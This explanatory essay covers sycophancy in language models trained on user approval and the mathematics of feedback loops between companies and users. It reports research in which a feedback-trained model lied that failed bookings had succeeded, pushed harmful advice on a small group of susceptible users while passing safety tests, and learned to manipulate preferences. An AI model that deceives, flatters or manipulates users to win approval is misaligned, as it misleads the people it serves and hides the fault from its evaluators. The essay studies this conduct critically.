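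The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. In the table's row for weight 0.4, a penalty of 0.2 brings agreement back to 20%. This prevents training from increasing sycophancy but does not reduce it below the starting level. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, because training against a flawed detector could teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

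Sycophancy also comes from stages of training other than preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from before assistant training to release. All the base models already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objected mostly appeared later. In one model family, it was strongest after training on example responses, and preference training then reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage. OpenAI also trains its updates on example responses, so this training could have contributed to the sycophancy in April.

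### Whose interests a thumbs-up leaves out

A thumbs-up records whether a response pleased the user at that moment. The user may later regret acting on the response, and it may harm people who never see the conversation. The company gains if the user returns, but can lose people's trust if they notice that the model flatters users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this conflict in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, using cases where the community had decided the poster was wrong. The models told the poster they were not at fault 51% of the time.

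In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The other person in the conflict, who might have wanted an apology, did not rate the responses. The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many participants failed to apologise.

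Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with others. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot mostly gave arguments for the person's initial view, but talking to it still moved people away from that view on average, compared with no conversation. It apparently gave enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made people more accurate.

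The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more sycophantic, it moved participants away from their initial views less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users in these experiments preferred roughly the level of agreement that commercial models already offered, rather than much less or much more. Training on average approval might therefore raise a model's agreement to that level but no further, although the average can hide small groups of users who reward worse behavior.

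### When a few users reward harmful answers

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied such groups in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been safety-trained and trained it in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. In a booking task, for example, it told users that a failed booking had succeeded, because the users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves.

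In another task, people asked the model for personal advice, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful choice. The model learned to recognise those users from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful choices, while still advising everyone else appropriately.

The college assistant neglected poorer students because it could not identify who needed the grant. Here the model could distinguish the groups, so it gave the minority exactly what the minority rewarded. Personalisation can prevent the kind of neglect seen in the college case, but it also creates the risk that a model will give a group whatever that group rewards.

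Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with these users as 2% of the total. An average over all users would also look reassuring, since 98% of them received ordinary advice.

The researchers tried mixing standard safety data into the training. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

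Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be susceptible, so the study cannot show how many real users would reward harmful advice. It does show that if even a few do, and the model can recognise them, training can teach the model to target them.

### Which version of the person should count

The simulated users in that experiment rated the model in fixed ways, but using a model can also change what real users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her fast food, which would have horrified her when she gave the original instructions.

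In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but seeing them changes his rating to +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step on. No single policy is best by both Bob's initial and later standards, and the model's equations cannot determine which standard should count.

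The researchers compare eight answers, each of which has a cost.

| Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views and block a genuine change of mind |
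| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up improvements the system could bring, and can still reward harmful influence |
| The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the system unable to do much |
| The person's at the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
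| One version chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it may still change the person |
| Every version's, so that all must prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing | May allow only inaction |

Even satisfying someone's initial wishes can change that person in ways they regret. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write poetry long after he had come to dislike it.

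Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second answer, because labellers judge a response after reading it, when any flattery has already had its effect. Collecting new feedback would not necessarily correct this influence, since a person the system has already changed may sincerely approve of the result. Once the system has converted Bob, another round of comparisons would show that he wants more conspiracy theories.

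Their analysis also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's proposed remedies, to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This would help with clickbait, which users approve of at first but are disappointed by later, but it would not help Bob, because the system gains more by converting him the longer it can collect his later ratings.

The researchers do not claim that one of the eight answers is right. They note that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person matters. The last answer is too strict to govern everything an assistant does, but developers could use it as a warning. If a person would have objected to a change beforehand and approves of it only afterwards, their approval is weak evidence that the assistant helped them.

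### Whether assistants have become less sycophantic

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Other plans included an optional early test with volunteers and a choice of default personalities. Blocking releases on testers' judgement most directly addresses the decision that failed in April. A choice of personalities gives users more control, but it could also let them choose flattery if they want it.

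Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show no steady decline in sycophancy across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reported average sycophancy scores for three generations of Google's Gemini models: 1.43 for 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The scores for 2.0 and 3.0 were not reliably different. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

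A falling sycophancy score can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues distinguish how strongly a user's claim pushes a model towards a wrong answer from how strongly the model preferred the right one beforehand. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 1 point of log-odds and a user's claim moves it 2 points towards a wrong one, so it switches. If further training raises its initial preference to 5 points, the same 2-point shift no longer changes the answer. The model looks less sycophantic, although the user's claim influences it just as much.

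Despite that firmness, models often switched to a user's wrong answer in conversation. The models with assistant training did so on 12–52% of questions they could otherwise answer correctly when the user suggested the wrong answer in the original question, and on 61–100% when the user suggested it after the model had already answered. The tests used multiple-choice questions and did not cover models that reason before they answer.

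Longer conversations reveal sycophancy in recent models too. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models with simulated users who repeated requests and pushed back over ten turns, and the models often gave in. The researchers chose scenarios likely to provoke sycophancy, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score honesty and emotional support separately. An assistant can acknowledge a manager's frustration and still say that a missed deadline does not prove sabotage. A single thumbs-down cannot show whether the manager disliked the correction or the way the assistant gave it.

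## Two stakeholders in an endless loop: the Owner and the Public

OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, so the episode cannot show where years of training on users' approval would lead. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a simplified loop that never stops and work out which outputs survive. The two stakeholders are the Owner, the company that develops the model, and the Public, everyone who uses it and decides which outputs to share, upvote or ignore. Each side selects outputs it prefers, and the Owner trains the next model to imitate them, without using a reward model.

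### One round in numbers

Each round has four steps:

1. The Owner draws a pool of outputs from the current data and selects from it.
2. The company trains the next model on the selected outputs.
3. The Public sees a pool of the new model's outputs and keeps some of them.
4. The outputs that the Public kept join the dataset, from which the Owner draws the next pool.

The selection rule extends the Bradley-Terry model from two outputs to a pool of *K*. Outputs with higher scores are more likely to be picked, but any output can be. The formula for its effect comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, who studied the loop with a single selector. Selection multiplies the share of each output *x* by a weight:

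$$H(x) = K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(Y_1)} + \cdots + e^{r(Y_{K-1})}}\right]$$

Here *r* is the selector's score, and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the other outputs in the pool, drawn at random from the current mix. An output becomes more common if its weight is above 1.

With pools of two, an output's weight is twice its chance of beating a random opponent. Suppose outputs A, B and C each start with a one-third share. The Owner scores them 1, 1 and 0, and the Public scores them 0, 1 and 1. When the Owner selects, A faces A or B two-thirds of the time and wins half of those contests. It faces C the rest of the time and wins 73% of those. Its average chance of winning is 0.577, so its weight is 1.15 and its share rises to 38.5%.

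| Output | At the start | After the Owner selects | After the Public selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an Owner's favourite | 33.3% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| B, a favourite of both | 33.3% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| C, a Public's favourite | 33.3% | 23.1% | 27.2% |

If the next round starts from what the Public kept, B reaches 58% after two rounds, 71% after three and 88% after five.

The paper's equations are less clear about how the Public's choices affect the next round. In them, the next model is trained only on the Owner's selection, and the paper assumes that the dataset has about the same mix as the model's outputs. Taken literally, this gives the Public no influence on the model, so A and B would each approach 50% and C would disappear. The paper's conclusions about the Public hold only if its choices affect the next round, as they do in this example.

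### What survives in the long run

Falahati and colleagues prove three results, which depend on whether the two sides give their highest scores to the same outputs.

If the Owner and the Public have identical favourites, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. When they agree on a single best output, the model eventually produces only that one. Complete agreement between a company and its users therefore does not protect variety, and the researchers suggest some disagreement may be needed to preserve it.

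If the Owner and the Public share some favourites, only those remain, as B does in the example. The loop removes anything that only one side likes best, which could include specialised or unusual work.

If the Owner and the Public have no favourites in common, then under the theorem the Owner determines the range of options and the Public chooses within it. For example, the Owner might like P and Q equally and R less, while the Public likes R best and prefers Q to P. In that case, according to the theorem, only Q survives.

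When several outputs survive, they keep their original proportions. Two surviving outputs that started at 20% and 10% end at two-thirds and one-third, because the Owner and the Public each give both outputs the same weight in every round.

### Why going first matters

The Owner selects outputs before the Public sees any. If the Owner kept only its favourites, the Public could choose only among those, much as users of a platform choose among posts that its algorithm has already filtered. If the Public selected first, the Owner would have to choose from what the Public kept.

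Bradley-Terry selection makes outputs the Owner dislikes rarer without eliminating them, so the Public can make them common again. Suppose there are only two outputs, X and Y, with equal shares and pools of two. The Owner scores X one point higher, and the Public scores Y one point higher. Everything else is balanced, so the order of selection decides the outcome. If the Owner goes first, X has 50.6% after a full round and slowly takes over. If the Public goes first, Y takes over.

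If the Public scores Y three points higher, Y rises to 60% in the first round and eventually takes over, even though the Owner still goes first. This contradicts the third result, at least when each round starts from what the Public kept. X also disappears when the Owner and the Public each have a one-point preference and X's starting share is below about 44%.

With very large pools, order has no effect. Ferbach and colleagues show that the weight then becomes proportional to e^(*r*), so a full round multiplies each output's probability by one such factor for the Owner and another for the Public. The output with the highest total score therefore wins in either order. A side could then gain by exaggerating its scores, although Falahati and colleagues claim that neither side benefits from misreporting. The Owner's advantage is therefore most convincing when its filter is strict, for example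 when a safety rule blocks a kind of answer entirely.

### Three conditions that conflict

Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem, in the tradition of Arrow's. When the two sides have different favourites, the loop cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- **Full coverage:** some outputs that only the Owner likes best survive, and so do some that only the Public likes best.
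- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the two sides' preferences does not change the outcome.
- **Independence from the start:** the outcome is the same whatever the initial shares, provided every output is present.

The conflict comes from repeated multiplication. An output with even a slightly lower combined weight than another shrinks relative to it in every round, so two rival favourites can both survive only if their combined weights are equal. Their relative shares then never change, so the outcome depends on their starting shares. Giving one side priority would remove that dependence, but it would break the symmetry and eliminate the other side's favourite.

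The balance is also fragile. If two outputs start equally common and the pools are very large, a difference of 0.1 in their total scores makes one about 150 times as common as the other after 50 rounds.

The researchers conclude that designers must choose which condition to give up. Designers have less choice than this suggests, because in the researchers' own long-run results full coverage fails whenever the favourites differ, and giving up one of the other two conditions would not restore it.

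*Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, finds that training on a mixture of competing preferences can maintain a range of behaviours, whereas applying the preferences in sequence can lead to collapse. This is because mixing averages the two sides' weights instead of multiplying them. For example, with one-point preferences and very large pools, the Owner gives a favourite output that has become rare a weight of about 2.72, and the Public gives it about 0.37. In sequence, these weights multiply to 1, so the output's share does not recover. If each side selects half of the training data, the weights average about 1.54, and the output becomes more common again.

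### The paper's simulations

In the first simulation, outputs were points on a plane, and each side preferred the points inside its own circle. The circles were identical, overlapping or separate. In each round, the Owner selected 100 points, a simple statistical model learned from them and generated 200 more, and the Public kept 50. After 100 rounds, the points had gathered in the shared circle, in the overlap, or in the part of the Owner's circle that the Public preferred, respectively.

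This matches the theorems. But both sides' scores fell at the same rate outside their circles, so the test could not show whether a Public with stronger preferences would have pulled the points out of the Owner's circle.

The second simulation used GPT-2 and sentences from Wikipedia, with preferences about response length. When the Owner and the Public both wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four words within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges overlapped, it settled at three to four words. When the ranges did not overlap, the average first approached the Owner's range and then settled at around four words as the Public's choices lengthened the responses.

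That last result is ambiguous because the paper gives two different ranges for the Owner. If the Owner wanted three to four words and the Public five to six, an average of four is the length in the Owner's range that the Public would prefer, as the theorem predicts. If the Owner wanted one to three words, as the main text states, four is outside the Owner's range and looks more like a compromise.

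### Keeping original data in the loop

The theorems assume that the original data shrink to a negligible share of the dataset. Ferbach and colleagues found a similar collapse with one selector and no original data. With very large pools, *t* rounds of selection and retraining have the same effect as RLHF with a KL penalty weight, β, of 1/*t*. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1, which almost eliminates the lower-scoring answer in the first section's example. So a company that never runs RLHF can still optimise its models for users' preferences by training on what users chose to keep.

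The selector doesn't have to intend this narrowing. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on its own pictures, selecting those that an image classifier recognised most confidently. They did not select pictures by type, but some types became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the types stayed roughly equally common and the classifier's average confidence still rose.

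A fixed share of original data works because selection cannot change it. If two-thirds of the training data is original, every output keeps at least two-thirds of its original frequency, however much the selectors dislike it. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the analysis to raters who disagree with one another. Without original data, a tiny change in scores can produce a completely different final model. They prove that the loop is stable when the share of original data exceeds (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the pool size. This threshold is half for pools of two and three-quarters for pools of four.

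Keeping the original data in every round preserves only what those data contain, so if the first dataset has no answers that mention the Pell Grant, keeping it will not help the students who need such answers. A small share of original data may also be too little to protect against sabotage. In experiments with malicious selectors, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage they caused.

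### Accumulating data and model collapse

Models can also deteriorate when nobody selects their outputs. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality that occurs when each model learns from the previous model's outputs. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories. In each round, they either replaced the old data with the latest model's outputs or added those outputs to all the earlier data. Successive models got worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. Size alone does not explain the difference, because models still got worse when the old data was replaced with a set of synthetic stories as large as the accumulated dataset.

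For a simple linear model, they also calculated the error exactly. With replacement, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the first round's. With accumulation, the multiple is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

which never exceeds 1.65. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and 1.63 times in the second.

The original data's share falls to 1/*n* in this experiment, so it shrinks towards zero as it does in *The Alignment Game*. A shrinking share evidently does not cause collapse by itself. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied random errors and left selection by people to future work. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out, a selector pushes in the same direction every time.

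Combining the two set-ups suggests that accumulation would slow the narrowing but not stop it. Suppose each round adds an equal-sized batch of selected outputs, and a rare, disliked output has a weight of 0.54. With replacement, its share would fall by 46% in every round. With accumulation, round *n* reduces it by only about 0.46/*n*. These reductions still add up without limit, as the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, so the output eventually disappears. But the total number of rounds must grow about 4.5-fold for its share to halve. A company that retrains a few times a year might never reach the long-run result.

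Falahati and colleagues also assume that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly. In practice, an answer that makes up one output in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000, even if nobody dislikes it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw such losses in an image model trained on faces. With accumulated data, it kept broad differences such as gender but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Imperfect training can also add variety, because a model can produce answers that were not in its data. The formula rules this out because an output with a share of zero stays at zero.

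Models from several companies may also learn from one another's outputs. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), selecting one model's training data can then distort or even reverse the intended effect on alignment, which a loop with a single model cannot capture.

### When preferences follow the model

*The Alignment Game* keeps the Owner's and the Public's scores fixed, though it says a realistic analysis would let them change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. In each round, the new preference is a weighted average of the old one and the model's average output. Early advantages therefore reinforce themselves, because users' tastes shift towards common outputs and users then select those outputs more often.

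If the company trains only on selected outputs, any output with a large enough early lead can take over, and users come to prefer it. With enough original data, the model and the preferences settle at the same point wherever they begin. But the proof requires so much original data that, even with fairly soft selection, fewer than three training examples in 1,000 could come from the model.

Their experiments with an image generator were more encouraging. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and the researchers trained the model only on selected pictures, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over when users initially preferred them instead. With 90% original data, all ten types of picture stayed close to equal in both cases. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most about 18% over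 the whole run. Aeroplanes therefore took over mostly because of the selection effect that Ferbach and colleagues had already found with fixed preferences.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the choice of original data could protect less popular types. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. When the original data had equal numbers of every type and half the training set was synthetic, all four fell to between 5.9% and 7.7%. When the original data was chosen to favour them, all four stayed above 8%, even though two-thirds of the training set was synthetic. A developer could protect a minority's preferred answers in the same way, but would first have to decide which answers to protect and how common they should be.

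### Whether people's views narrow too

Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed people's opinions on the subject they were writing about, and in which people produced less varied work with AI. These experiments show that a model can influence its users, but not that the influence feeds back into the model and grows.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that it does. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. People gather their own evidence and also listen to the AI, which learns from what all of them believe. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The group becomes confident in a false value when

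$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both values are above 0.1. With one person, at least one side has to trust the other more than itself, so a personal model would need much greater trust to have this effect. The model leaves out people talking to one another, checking facts, or discounting the AI because they know it learns from them.

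The researchers next used a language model to simulate 100 people. They held views on political and social questions from a Reddit forum, and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised the group's opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of views. This result shows how one language model defers when researchers tell it to trust an authority, and people may behave quite differently.

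Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. An analysis that followed the most active users individually over time also found a decline after new versions. This decline was statistically significant on two of the six measures but narrowly missed significance on the main one (p = 0.07).

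This is weak evidence that people's views are narrowing. The messages show what people chose to discuss with a chatbot, not what they believed, and a new version may have been better suited to certain tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why variety fell on those dates. They suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run on their own users and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers.
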